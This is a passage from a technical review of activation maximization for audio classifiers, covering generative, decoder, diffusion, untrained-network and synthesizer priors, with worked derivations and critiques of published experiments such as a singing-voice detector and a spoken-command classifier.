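Here $g$ is a random transformation, which in the paper crops the image to about a quarter of its area and adds noise. The magnitudes $r$ never change, so high-frequency noise cannot grow, and there is no penalty weight to adjust. The choice of phase is based on experiments showing that people recognize objects in images more by phase than by magnitude.

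Unlike the audio studies, this one measured the effect of its constraint. In the experiment, 174 people predicted which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more. Those who had first seen magnitude-constrained images optimized for the unit did significantly better than those who had seen images from the older Fourier method. The Fourier group did no better than people who had seen no optimized images.

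The group also removed one component at a time and computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the optimized images are more like natural ones. The full method had an FID of 211. Without the random crop and noise, the FID rose to 324.5, slightly worse than the older method's 312.5 when that was also run without transformations. Most of the improvement in FID therefore depended on the random transformations, although even without them the magnitude constraint had a small advantage on another measure of plausibility. The transformations also lowered the unit's response, from a logit of 11.7 to about 5.

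The method remains in use for images. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) applies it to groups of neurons and to dictionary features. In one vision transformer, with the same prior for both targets, 11% of the images optimized for neurons kept the original label, compared with 99% of those optimized for dictionary features.

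There appears to be no published test on sound. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026), which transplants phases and magnitudes inside image networks, names audio as the natural next case but leaves it for future work. The most direct audio version would fix the magnitudes of a whole clip at their average over many recordings and optimize only the phases. The search could then produce a click by lining up the phases, but it could not produce a steady note, because a note needs its energy concentrated in a few frequencies. One second of sound at 16,000 samples per second has about 8,000 separate frequencies, so if the average spectrum were flat, the partials at 200, 400 and 600 Hz would hold only 3/8,000 of the energy. Real average spectra are not flat, but they still spread the energy widely.

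Fixing the magnitudes in every short window, by contrast, is too restrictive. Those magnitudes make up the spectrogram, and a network that takes a mel-spectrogram receives nothing else, so the phases would have no effect on any unit and the gradient would be zero.

A third option is to take the magnitudes from a recording that already activates the unit. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) does this for images with the magnitudes of the starting picture, and finds the results slightly noisier and lower in contrast than with a plain Fourier parameterization. It suggests that the method is over-constrained in this setting. With sound, a result for "dog bark" would begin with the exact frequency content of a real bark, and a listener who recognized it might be responding to that content.

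### What the experiments compared

None of the audio studies measured the effect of changing one constraint while keeping everything else the same. Their conclusions are based mostly on what the researchers themselves saw or heard.

| Study | Comparison | Evidence about the results |
|---|---|---|
| Ardila and colleagues | None reported | Their own listening |
| Zhang and colleagues | Network with and without pre-training | Their own viewing and listening |
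| Herrmann | None reported | Published clips |
| Trenaman | Frequency domain preferred to waveform, with no data | Own listening |
| Afonja and colleagues | None for the search | Plots, and a sine-wave test of one filter |
| Fel and colleagues (images only) | Methods, and ingredients removed in turn | Numerical scores and 174 participants |

These methods are hard to compare fairly because each has its own settings, and a poor choice can make a good method look bad, as *Feature Visualization* acknowledges for its own Fourier images. The image results also show that a constraint can make the output more natural just by lowering the response. An audio test should therefore compare sounds that excite the unit equally strongly, for example at the level of its best dataset examples. It should also include a few units whose preferred sound is already known from a test like the sine-wave sweep,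 to reveal when a penalty or a shift has removed a partial that the unit detects.

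## Generative models as priors

A hand-written prior encodes someone's guess about what plausible sounds have in common, while a generative model learns this from recordings. The model can supply the probability of an input, or the gradient of that probability's logarithm, which is the part of the Bayesian update rule that is hardest to write by hand.

### Origins in image research

Mishra and colleagues trace learned priors to image work that Anh Nguyen's group published in 2016. The group trained a network to turn one layer's activations back into realistic images, then searched over activations instead of pixels. The optimized images were much easier to interpret than those made with hand-written priors. But each layer needed its own trained prior, and the method seemed to depend on the prior and the classifier having similar architectures.

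In 2017 the group added a prior on the activations themselves, using a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from corrupted data. A denoiser never computes a probability, but it does give the gradient. If $r(h)$ is the best possible reconstruction of a noisy code $h$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(h)=\frac{r(h)-h}{\sigma^2}$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy codes. For example, suppose the clean codes are single numbers from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma=0.5$. The noisy codes have a variance of 1.25, so the gradient at $h=2$ is $-2/1.25=-1.6$. The best denoiser moves 2 to 1.6, a correction of $-0.4$, and $-0.4/0.25$ is also $-1.6$. Diffusion models rely on the same identity.

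### Searching over latent codes

Mishra and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator $g$ turns a random latent code $z$ into an artificial example, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these examples from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generator's output more realistic. *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (2018) had already used GANs to generate one-second sounds, either as waveforms or as spectrograms that can be approximately converted to audio.

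With the generator in place, the search adjusts the code instead of the sound:

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\bigl[a(g(z))+\lambda\log p_z(z)\bigr]$$

Here $p_z$ is the distribution that supplied random codes during training. Mishra and colleagues used 128 independent standard normal numbers, so $\log p_z(z)$ is $-\|z\|^2/2$ plus a constant. Plain gradient ascent then becomes

$$z_{n+1}=z_n+\eta\,\bigl[J^\top\nabla a(g(z_n))-\lambda z_n\bigr]$$

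$J$ is the generator's Jacobian, which lists how fast each output value changes with each number in the latent code. Many GANs draw this code from a uniform distribution, but Mishra and colleagues avoided doing so because they needed a density with a usable gradient.

Ignoring the $\lambda$ term, one step changes the spectrogram by approximately $\eta JJ^\top\nabla a$. This explains how a generator can remove noise that a penalty leaves in place. In the earlier "dog bark" filter, most of the energy was in a noise-like pattern $r$. If no small change to the code adds any of $r$ to the output, then $J^\top r=0$ and only the bark part of the filter affects the step.

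The same matrix can add changes that the unit does not respond to. Suppose raising one latent number makes the voice louder and the drums quieter, and the unit responds only to the voice. Gradient ascent will raise that number, and the drums will fade. A listener might conclude that drums lower the unit's response, but they fade only because the generator links their volume to the voice's.

### A singing-voice detector and a pop-music generator

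Mishra and colleagues studied a singing detector, an eight-layer convolutional network that predicts whether someone is singing at the centre of a 1.6-second excerpt. Trained on a collection of French pop songs, it misclassified about 8% of the test data. The group trained the generator on pop tracks from the Free Music Archive to keep the data simple and close to the detector's training music. The generator produced mel-spectrograms in the detector's format, so the search covered its 128 inputs instead of the spectrogram's 9,200 values. Unlike the 2016 image priors, this generator would work for any layer, or for another classifier with the same input.

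The group tried 27 settings, combining three step sizes, three values of $\lambda$ and three numbers of steps. For each setting, they optimized 50 random codes and recorded the detector's responses, measured before the sigmoid. They compared these with the 50 highest responses to real excerpts from the detector's training songs, using a Fréchet distance:

$$D=(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(s_r-s_g)^2$$

$\mu_r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of responses to real excerpts, and $\mu_g$ and $s_g$ are those for generated ones. The aim is to reject settings whose responses are too weak, far too strong or too uniform.

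| Setting | Step size | $\lambda$ | Steps | Distance $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 | 1.654 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.01 | 500 | 35.880 |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1557.733 |

Neither term of $D$ can be negative, so the average generated response differed from the average real response by at most 1.3 in the best setting, 6.0 in the median setting and 39.5 in the worst. In the worst setting, responses reached 78. The spectrograms were extremely sparse, with peak energies ten times those of real music.

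With the best setting, the group then maximized and minimized the response from the same four random codes:

| Response | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | −0.50 | −0.94 | 1.55 | −3.47 |
| After maximizing | 5.83 | 5.52 | 6.10 | 2.96 |
| After minimizing | −6.23 | −7.21 | −6.45 | −6.36 |

For the first code, maximizing raised the predicted probability of singing from 0.38 to 0.997. The maximized spectrograms had more harmonic content, little energy below the range of the human voice and few drum hits. The minimized ones had stronger drum hits and more bass. Mishra and colleagues report that initial listening tests confirmed these differences.

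The paired design is the best part of this experiment because both versions came from the same code and generator, so the difference between them must depend on the detector. The pop-like quality they share need not depend on it. The cause of the missing drums is still unclear, because the generator may have learned to trade drums for voice. Removing the drum hits from a spectrogram by hand and measuring the detector's response again would settle the question.

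Mishra's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Machine Listening* (2020), repeated the study in more detail. The generator's training set contained about 18,000 tracks. Mishra optimized 50 sounds to maximize the response and 50 to minimize it. The maximizing sounds had more energy above 4,000 Hz, which would fit consonants such as "s". The thesis used the Griffin-Lim algorithm to produce the audio, so no learned vocoder could have added voices. Mishra judged these sounds by informal listening, and a later test with 23 participants supported the conclusions.

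The distance $D$ uses only the detector's responses, so a search without a generator would also achieve a low $D$ if it stopped when its noise produced suitable responses. A low $D$ may also be the wrong goal. Mishra points out that real excerpts with singing usually contain instruments too, which lower the response, so a sound containing only a voice could reasonably produce a higher response than any real excerpt. In the thesis, the median setting gave clear results from some codes and less realistic ones from others.

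### Stopping early as a constraint

The worst setting took ten times as many steps as the best, and each step was ten times as large. Both settings used $\lambda=0.001$, so the weight of the prior cannot explain why one distance is over 900 times the other.

Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, changes each latent number by at most about one step size per step. Each number could therefore move by about $0.01\times100=1$ in the best setting, or one standard deviation of the random codes, and by 100 in the worst. The product of step size and number of steps was 1 in the best setting and 100 in the worst for each of four targets in the thesis: maximizing and minimizing the original detector's output, and maximizing each output of a second detector with separate "vocal" and "non-vocal" neurons. The best $\lambda$ was 0.001 for two targets and 0.1 for the other two.

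A rough calculation shows that the smaller $\lambda$ had little effect. A random code of 128 numbers has a squared length of about 128, so its penalty is $0.001\times64=0.064$. Doubling the code's length would add about 0.19 to the penalty, while the four maximized responses rose by an average of 5.9. If each latent number moved by 1, the gain was about 0.046 per number. At that rate, the penalty would not balance the gain until the latent numbers averaged 46.

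Such extreme codes probably explain the energetic spectrograms. The generator's hidden layers use leaky ReLUs, and its output has a lower limit but no upper one, so multiplying a code by ten also multiplies the log-energies by ten, apart from constant offsets. A generator with a bounded output would fail differently, but it still wouldn't have been trained on codes like these.

The best results stayed realistic mostly because they remained close to the random code they started from, which already produced something like a pop excerpt. As with a search that starts from a real recording, the changes from the starting sound are the evidence about the unit. Mishra and colleagues chose the step size and number of steps partly to preserve variety among the results, but the objective does not require the results to stay near their starting codes.

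### Is a probable code a probable sound?

Mishra and colleagues would have preferred to use the density of real spectrograms, $\log p(x)$, but they had no way to compute it. They used $\log p_z(z)$ instead, on the grounds that the two should be approximately proportional if the generator is well trained. The change-of-variables formula gives a way to test this. If different codes always produce different outputs, then

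$$\log p_g(g(z))=\log p_z(z)-\tfrac12\log\det(J^\top J)$$

where $p_g$ is the density of generated sounds, measured along the 128-dimensional surface that they occupy among all arrays of 9,200 numbers. The determinant measures how much the generator stretches a small region of codes. Where it stretches more, the sounds are further apart and their density is lower. Apart from a constant, the two log-densities agree only if the generator stretches all regions equally.

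Suppose a single latent number $z$ with a standard normal prior sets the loudness $x=e^z$. The most probable code is $z=0$, which gives a loudness of 1. But the log density of the loudness, $\log p_g(x)$, is $-z^2/2-z$ plus a constant, which is highest at $z=-1$, where the loudness is about 0.37.

Better training does not remove this difference. In one dimension, a perfect generator must satisfy $|g'(z)|=p_z(z)/p(g(z))$. This ratio is constant only if the real data also follow a normal distribution, in which case the generator would only have to shift and rescale its normally distributed input, and there would be little reason to train one.

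If the generator stretches all 128 directions 10% more at one code than at another, the log densities of the two sounds differ by $128\ln1.1\approx12.2$. Across random codes, $\log p_z(z)$ has a standard deviation of only 8, so the missing term can be larger than the term the objective includes. This hardly mattered in the best setting for the singing detector, because $\lambda=0.001$ made both terms tiny.

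A large $\lambda$ also pulls the search towards short codes, which the generator rarely received in training. The most probable code is all zeros, but nearly all random codes have a length close to $\sqrt{128}$, or 11.3. Fixing the length at 11.3, much as the 2009 method fixed the norm of an image, would avoid this problem.

### Sounds the generator cannot make

The search can only return sounds within the generator's range, whatever the value of $\lambda$. If the singing detector responded even more strongly to a siren or a solo violin than to a voice, a generator trained only on pop might be unable to produce that sound. The search would then return the pop-like sound with the highest response, and a listener would hear singing. The experiment could therefore find false alarms that occur in pop music but miss those caused by other sounds.

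According to *An Adversarial Framework for Generating Unseen Images by Activation Maximization*, most GAN-based methods need a generator trained on some images of the target class. Otherwise, they tend to produce the class from the generator's training data that most activates the target unit. In audio, a generator trained only on speech could therefore produce a convincing human voice for a unit that detects cellos.

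An experimenter can look for such gaps by checking whether the generator can reproduce the recordings that excite the unit most. *Latent Vector Recovery of Audio GANs* (2020) addresses this inverse problem of finding a code from which a generator can rebuild a given sound. If the best reconstruction of a cello recording is poor and barely excites the unit, the generator may be unsuitable for that unit, but the search may also have got stuck before finding a better code.

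### Emotional speech

In the blog post *Results*, shinshoji01 used a GAN in the same way for classifiers that recognize emotion in speech, with neutral, sad, angry and happy as the targets. Three classifiers took mel-spectrograms as input (a WaveNet, an LSTM and a convolutional network), and two took raw waveforms (a WaveNet and an LSTM). For each emotion, the post presents the starting sound and the results from all five classifiers. It gives no scores or listener ratings, so readers can rank the classifiers only by listening.

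Comparing several classifiers is useful because those with the same input format can share a generator. If optimizing the same starting sound for "angry" produced similar speech with all three spectrogram classifiers, the shared features could come from the generator or from acoustic cues that all three had learned. Differences between the results would have to come from the classifiers. Comparisons between waveform and spectrogram classifiers are harder to interpret because the generator and the method of producing audio also change.

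The experiments also included a conditional GAN, which receives an emotion label as an extra input and so can produce angry speech without a classifier. To find out what the classifier contributes, an experimenter has to keep the label fixed, for instance at "neutral", and see whether optimizing the latent code still makes the voice angrier.

### Diffusion guidance step by step

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes a clean spectrogram $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ to produce $x_t=\alpha_tx_0+\sigma_t\varepsilon$, with less signal and more noise as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The network learns the score, $\nabla\log p_t(x_t)$, which is the direction in which the noisy spectrogram becomes more probable. Learning the score is equivalent to learning to predict the noise, by the same identity that links denoising to gradients.

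Bayes' rule shows how to steer the model towards a class $y$:

$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid y)=\nabla\log p_t(x_t)+\nabla\log p_t(y\mid x_t)$$

A diffusion model supplies the first term and a classifier supplies the second, so the sum has the same form as activation maximization with a prior. Generation proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a spectrogram of pure Gaussian noise.
2. Compute the score with the diffusion model.
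3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for the chosen class and multiply it by a guidance strength $\gamma$.
4. Add the two and use the sum to take a small step towards a less noisy spectrogram, usually with a little fresh noise.
5. Repeat at lower and lower noise levels until the spectrogram is clean.

With $\gamma=1$ the sum follows Bayes' rule, and higher values push harder towards the class. Because of the fresh noise, repeated runs give different examples of the class.

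The classifier has to handle noisy audio because almost all its inputs are noisy until the last few steps. A classifier trained only on clean speech may confidently label pure noise as "seven", and its gradient will then push the audio in a direction unrelated to speech. A classifier trained on noisy examples gives each of the ten digits a probability near 0.1 when there is too much noise to identify the digit, so its gradient is weak at first and grows as speech emerges.

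### Generating digits with a speech classifier

Guidance normally requires two separate networks, a classifier and a diffusion model. In *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation*, Makarov and Gerkmann (2026) built most of the diffusion model from the classifier. They trained the classifier on noisy mel-spectrograms of the spoken digits zero to nine, froze its weights, and added a smaller network that learned to compute the score from the classifier's internal activations.

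The added network also received a set of gradients. If $f_y(x)$ is the classifier's logit for digit $y$, one can define an approximate density for the input:

$$\log p(x)=\log\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}+\text{constant}$$

Its gradient points towards inputs with higher logits, whichever digit they belong to. Following this gradient directly would be activation maximization for all ten digits at once. Makarov and Gerkmann instead measured it at several internal layers and passed it to the added network.

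With a guidance strength of 3, the combined model performed about as well as a conventional diffusion model with a separate classifier. Their automatically predicted listener ratings were 3.26 and 3.25, respectively. Both scored 0.03 on a measure of distance between generated and real speech, computed from another speech classifier's activations. The conventional model did better on a second distance measure, based on a general audio network, scoring 0.82 against the combined model's 1.02 (lower is better). The combined model had 12.3 million parameters in total, half the conventional model's 24.5 million, and needed 28% less computation per step.

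Makarov and Gerkmann also trained the added network on only 3% of the recordings, on three of the digits, or on a single digit, while the classifier had learned from all ten digits. Guidance improved the results in every case, and the combined model consistently beat a conventional model with the same restricted data and the same classifier. This is most likely because the classifier's activations contain information about how the missing digits sound. A classifier can therefore hold much more usable information about speech than one would expect from the noise that an unconstrained search produces.

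However, a drawback of using this model as a prior for studying the classifier is that it shares a network with the unit, so the two are not independent. If the classifier's representation of "seven" is distorted, the prior may have the same distortion and make it sound natural. The experiment also used a pretrained neural vocoder, another learned prior.

### Score distillation

Score distillation uses a diffusion model to adjust the settings of another sound source, for example a synthesizer. Richter-Powell, Torralba and Lorraine (2025), in *Score Distillation Sampling for Audio*, adapted it from a method for turning text into 3D objects. The synthesizer produces a sound $x(\theta)$ from its settings $\theta$. The procedure adds noise to a compressed version of that sound, and a text-to-audio diffusion model removes the noise with a prompt such as "kick drum, bass, reverb" as a guide. The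 denoised sound $\hat x$ is usually a slightly better match for the prompt, so the settings move in that direction:

$$\theta_{n+1}=\theta_n+\eta\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat x-x\bigr]$$

The average is over different noise levels and random noise samples. Richter-Powell and colleagues compared spectrograms instead of waveforms, computing them with several window lengths to give more weight to sharp attacks and high frequencies. They also ran a few denoising steps per update, which reduced chirps and glitches.

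One of their synthesizers imitates objects being struck. It models the object as a sum of fading tones,

$$o(t)=\sum_n a_n\,e^{-d_nt}\cos(\omega_nt)$$

where $a_n$ is a tone's strength, $d_n$ its rate of decay and $\omega_n$ its frequency. Slow decay gives a ringing sound, and fast decay gives a thud. The synthesizer models the room's echo as a sum of fading noise bands and combines it with the object's sound. Starting from random settings, score distillation adjusted the strengths, decay rates and frequencies.

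Richter-Powell and colleagues measured the results with CLAP, a network that scores how well a sound matches a text. With one synthesizer, optimization raised the score by 0.10 for "kick drum, bass, reverb" and by 0.18 for "hitting pot with wooden spoon". With a simple frequency-modulation synthesizer, it raised the score by 0.13 for the drum prompt but only 0.01 for the pot prompt. Both synthesizers were tested with the same diffusion model and prompts, so the difference shows that the synthesizer also constrains the result.

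The researchers did not collect large-scale listener ratings. In a separate experiment on splitting mixed recordings into their sources, most of the errors came at the end of the clips. They suspect that the diffusion model is biased toward sounds that end in silence. If so, this bias could add silence to the end of an optimized sound even if it doesn't increase the unit's activation.

### From classes and prompts to internal units

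A sound generated from the text prompt "kick drum" reflects what the diffusion model learned about kick drums, so it provides no information about the network under study. Class guidance involves a classifier, but the diffusion model may have learned the class just as well, so the sound may not reflect what the classifier learned. To study an internal unit, the experimenter has to remove the prompt and guide generation only with the unit's response.

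Mishra and colleagues' objective also works for internal units, since $a$ can be any differentiable function of the network's activations. They chose output neurons because the labels made the results easy to check. The other audio experiments with generative models described here also used classes or prompts. Trenaman and Herrmann maximized internal units of audio networks, but with hand-written priors.

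For an internal unit, the noise problem is harder to solve. If an experimenter retrains a digit classifier on noisy speech, it still has an output for "seven". If the experimenter retrains a speech encoder, its 412th dimension may detect something completely different. The original network has to stay as it is. One option is to estimate the clean sound at every step and give that to the network:

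$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t+\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)}{\alpha_t}$$

Early in the process this estimate is close to an average of many recordings, which is also unfamiliar to the network, though probably less so than pure noise. Score distillation would work better because only the diffusion model would receive noisy sounds, and the network under study would receive the synthesizer's clean output. The experimenter could add $\nabla a(x)$ to $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\hat x-x]$ in the update and leave the prompt empty.

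Guidance strength is also harder to choose, because Bayes' rule does not set the weight of a raw activation. Mishra and colleagues' distance could help because it requires only responses, not labels. The experimenter would choose the strength at which generated sounds excite the unit about as much as its best dataset examples do.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), an image method, uses a diffusion model to excite neurons in hidden layers as well as class outputs. The search adjusts the input to a language model, which fills in the blanks of a sentence, and the diffusion model turns that sentence into a picture. The objective is the raw activation for a hidden neuron or the log-probability for a class. On its own, this objective gave gradients too small for reliable progress, so the group added a second one that rewards words associated with high activations.

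In a test, 100 participants generally judged the resulting images closer in concept to the parts of real images that had activated the features than images from an earlier method, DiffExplainer. DiffExplainer, which optimizes the prompt as continuous numbers instead of words, did better on shape, texture and colour. A search through words could have the same weakness in audio. Many units in a speech encoder may respond to a brief rise in pitch or a particular onset of noise, and a text-to-audio model may not produce either reliably from a short English phrase.

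## Inputs produced by decoders, untrained networks and synthesizers

A generator can keep a search realistic even when the probability term has almost no weight, as in the singing-voice experiments. A simpler method drops that term altogether. The experimenter picks a function $d$ that turns a code $z$ into a sound or spectrogram, and searches over the code alone:

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\,a(d(z)),\qquad x^*=d(z^*)$$

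The function $d$ can be a decoder (the half of an autoencoder that rebuilds data from a latent code), a network with random weights, or a synthesizer whose settings are the code. In each case, the search covers only what $d$ can produce.

### Hard limits and penalties

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, write this kind of limit as a penalty that is zero for anything $d$ can produce and infinite for everything else. Ordinary penalties are finite, so a strong enough response can outweigh them.

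The earlier "dog bark" filter, with 1% of its energy in a bark-like pattern and 99% in noise, shows the difference. Suppose the input contains an amount $\alpha$ of the bark pattern and $\beta$ of the noise pattern, each scaled to length 1. The response is then $k(0.1\alpha+0.995\beta)$, where $k$ is the strength of the filter. If the experimenter subtracts a penalty $\mu\beta^2$ on the noise, the best amount of noise is

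$$\beta=\frac{0.995\,k}{2\mu}$$

A filter twice as strong lets in twice as much noise, so a penalty weight that suits one unit may be too small for another. A penalty of $\mu|\beta|$ keeps the noise out if $\mu$ is above $0.995k$, but below that value the noise grows without limit. If $d$ can produce the bark pattern but not the noise pattern, $\beta$ is zero for every $k$, and there is no penalty weight to adjust.

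The disadvantage is that the search cannot find a sound that $d$ cannot make, however strongly the network would respond to it. Limiting the search to $d$'s outputs also doesn't stop strange codes from producing strange sounds. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced this kind of search for images in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), and they still had to restrict the codes. They subtracted a small penalty on the code's length and clipped every number in the code to a range based on the codes of real images. The clipping substantially improved the pictures.

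Nguyen and colleagues also found that codes from a fully connected layer, where each number can affect the whole picture, produced much more coherent pictures than codes from convolutional layers, where each number describes a small area. The convolutional codes led to pictures full of repeated fragments. They suspect that with local codes the search has to adjust each area without information about the overall layout. An audio decoder with a separate code for each frame could fail in the same way and fill a clip with copies of one syllable, which a listener might mistake for a rhythm that the unit detects.

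### Spoken commands through a decoder

Soomro and colleagues applied this method to their convolutional classifier of 35 spoken commands, such as "off", "left" and "two", which labelled 82.75% of its test set correctly. They trained an autoencoder on the same collection of 105,829 recordings, connected its decoder to the classifier, and ran gradient ascent on the latent code. WaveNet again turned the resulting spectrograms into sound.

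For each command, the group started 10,000 searches from random spectrograms and 10,000 from random codes. They gave the results to a second classifier that had the same design but was not used in the search. In a separate test, listeners rated the clarity of some of the sounds from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Classifier alone | With decoder |
|---|---|---|
| From noise: original classifier chose the target | 96.8% | 92.1% |
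| From noise: second classifier chose the target | 7.6% | 67.5% |
| From noise: commands with an average rating above 1.5 | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |
| From real speech: average rating | 3.58 | 2.97 |

The second classifier's accuracy on spectrograms from the direct search was close to chance, which is 2.9% for 35 commands. It chose the target command about nine times as often when the search used the decoder. Accuracy ranged from about 12% to 92% across commands, and sounds optimized for "up", "tree" and "go" were often classified as other commands.

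Soomro and colleagues report that the decoder also helped the search reach higher activations. The direct search could have produced any spectrogram that the decoder can produce, so the highest possible activation without the decoder is at least as high as with it. The direct search must therefore have stopped well short of its maximum, which means the decoder made the search easier as well as narrower.

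The ratings from noise are still low. A rating of 1 meant completely unclear, with no speech structure, and 2 was the lowest rating for audible speech. Even with the decoder, 12 of the 35 commands were rated no higher than 1.5, halfway between the two. The decoder did not improve the ratings for the longer words "backward" and "forward". The group had also selected only sounds that reached the target class, and listeners saw the intended word before rating each sound, so the ratings don't show that anyone could have identified the word without seeing it first.

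The vocoder explains only part of this, since real speech still scored about 4 after passing through it. The random starting codes are a more likely cause. An ordinary autoencoder learns to decode the codes that its encoder produces from real recordings, and training does not determine its output for other codes, whereas a GAN's generator trains on random codes. The speech autoencoder's code layer also has no activation function, so the network does not limit the code's values. Clipping the codes to the range of real recordings, as in the image work, would be an easy improvement to test.

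When the search started from real speech, the ranking reversed. The direct search began with the recording, $x_0$, while the decoder search began with its reconstruction, $d(e(x_0))$, where $e$ is the encoder. Anything the autoencoder lost was therefore missing before the decoder search took its first step. Soomro and colleagues blame the decoder search's lower rating on artefacts from the autoencoder, especially smoothing.

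Training a network to minimize average error often smooths its output. Suppose that, given a code, a partial of height 1 is equally likely to lie in frequency bin 5 or bin 6. If the decoder picks one bin, its squared error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1. If it puts 0.5 in both bins, the error is always 0.5. Training therefore favours the blur, although neither original sound was blurred. Nguyen and colleagues used an image decoder trained with two additional objectives to counter this. One rewarded pictures that produced activations similar to the originals' in another network, and the other rewarded pictures that a discriminator classified as real.

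From noise, then, the decoder adds speech structure that the direct search fails to find. A real recording already has that structure, and the decoder removes some of its detail. An experimenter could avoid most of the loss by optimizing

$$x=x_0+d(z)-d(e(x_0))$$

At the start, $z=e(x_0)$ and $x$ is exactly the original recording. The search then adds only changes that the decoder can express. The decoder may no longer be able to produce the result itself, so this partly relaxes the hard limit.

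Soomro and colleagues also used the method to investigate why their classifier made mistakes. They optimized the codes of misclassified recordings for the correct command and plotted them with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Codes for the same command moved in the same direction whoever was speaking, which the group took as a strong sign that differences between speakers had contributed to the errors. This evidence is weak because the objective pushes every recording towards its command regardless of the speaker, so the codes could move together whatever had caused the mistakes.

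### Untrained networks

A decoder learns what speech is like from recordings. Ulyanov and colleagues showed that a convolutional network can be a useful prior for images before it has learned anything. They fixed the code $z$ as random noise and adjusted the network's weights $\theta$ instead, until its output matched a damaged image $x_0$:

$$\min_\theta\|f_\theta(z)-x_0\|^2$$

The only sources of information are the damaged image and the network's structure. With two million weights, the network can reproduce almost any image, including pure noise, but its structure helps by affecting what it learns first. It fitted natural images quickly, but white noise and images with shuffled pixels much more slowly. When it was fitted to a photograph with compression artefacts, its output was cleaner than the photograph after 2,400 steps, but the artefacts had returned by 50,000 steps.

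As with a GAN's generator, a small gradient step changes the output by approximately $\eta JJ^\top g$, where $J$ is the Jacobian with respect to the weights instead of the code, and $g$ is the direction in which the objective would move the output. If $JJ^\top$ multiplies natural patterns by 100 and noise patterns by 1, a restoration that has recovered 99% of the natural part will have fitted only about 4.5% of the noise. After 100 times as many steps, it will have fitted 99% of the noise too.

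Activation maximization has no target image to match. For a linear unit, the gradient $g$ is the filter $w$, and every step adds $JJ^\top w$ to the output. In the "dog bark" filter, $JJ^\top$ multiplies the bark's amplitude by 100 and leaves the noise unchanged, so the noise falls from 99% of the energy to about 1%. As long as $J$ stays roughly constant, the proportions of bark and noise don't depend on when the search stops. In a real network, $J$ changes with the weights, so stopping early may still help.

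In a longer version of the paper, Ulyanov (2017) also reports activation maximization of class scores from AlexNet and VGG-16. The untrained network gave more natural and interpretable images than a total-variation penalty for AlexNet, but the advantage was less clear for VGG-16. There appears to be no published equivalent for sound. The audio evidence for untrained networks comes from restoring damaged recordings and separating mixtures.

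It also suggests that network designs from image research are poorly suited to sound. In *Deep Audio Priors Emerge From Harmonic Convolutional Networks*, Freeman, Wu and colleagues found no strong evidence that existing audio architectures favour natural sounds. In one of their tests, described by Turetzky, Michelson and colleagues (2022) in *Deep Audio Waveform Prior*, the target was a noisy mixture of steady tones at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 Hz, and ordinary convolutional networks fitted the noise as quickly as the tones.

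An ordinary convolution combines neighbouring values, which suits photographs. In a spectrogram with frequencies 40 Hz apart, a filter three bins tall and centred on 200 Hz covers 160 to 240 Hz, which does not include the test tone's next partial at 400 Hz. Freeman and colleagues proposed a harmonic convolution, which combines values at whole-number multiples of a frequency, such as 200, 400 and 600 Hz. A network built from harmonic convolutions can produce a complete note as easily as an ordinary network produces a smooth patch.

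Dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between the values they combine, are a less specialized alternative to harmonic convolutions. A filter with a gap of five bins connects 200, 400 and 600 Hz, but the partials of a 240 Hz note are six bins apart, so the filter misses two of the three. *On the Design of Deep Priors for Unsupervised Audio Restoration* (Narayanaswamy, Thiagarajan and Spanias, 2021) therefore uses a range of gaps, doubling from 2 to 32 through the layers of a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and then enlarges it again. The design also adds more connections between layers. On piano recordings with Gaussian noise, it raised the signal-to-noise measure from 9.17 dB with ordinary convolutions to 12.50 dB. On speech, the measure rose from 6.85 to 8.15 dB. In a denoising example, the new design needed about a tenth as many steps as harmonic convolutions.

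The structure of the network is often only part of the prior. *Deep Audio Prior* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2019) separated mixtures of two sounds with four untrained U-Nets, two that produced the sounds and two that determined when each was active. It also gave neighbouring frames similar random inputs and penalized both changes over time and overlap between the two sounds. On 150 mixtures, the average signal-to-distortion ratio was −1.6 dB, better than the −3.4 dB of the best competing method without training data, but still negative, which means more distortion than signal. It is hard to say how much the untrained networks contributed and how much came from the hand-written penalties.

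Turetzky and colleagues worked directly on waveforms with a version of Demucs, a network designed to separate music into its sources. They left its weights untrained and removed the shortcuts between early and late layers, because these let the network fit noise too easily. With the noisy input at 2.5 dB, convolutional layers alone reached 3.07 dB at best, and adding recurrent layers, which process the sound in sequence, raised this to 5.42 dB. The method removed moderate echo but not strong echo, which has much the same structure as the sound itself.

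These figures are averages of the best moment in each run, and finding that moment requires comparing the output with the clean recording. Activation maximization has no such recording, so an experimenter would need another way to choose the moment, such as using the responses to the best dataset examples as a guide.

Untrained networks have learned nothing from recordings, so they can't add a word or a familiar voice to the optimized sound, which is a clear advantage for interpretation. But their architecture still biases the result. A network of harmonic convolutions would favour notes over hiss, and it could make a unit that detects rain seem to detect a hum. Maximizing a few noise-detecting units would show how strong this bias is.

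### Synthesizer settings as the input

A synthesizer restricts the search more than an untrained network does, and people can interpret its settings. Score distillation adjusts such settings with a diffusion model. *Creative Text-to-Audio Generation via Synthesizer Programming* (Cherep, Singh and Shand, 2024) is much closer to activation maximization because it adjusts them to maximize the output of a fixed network.

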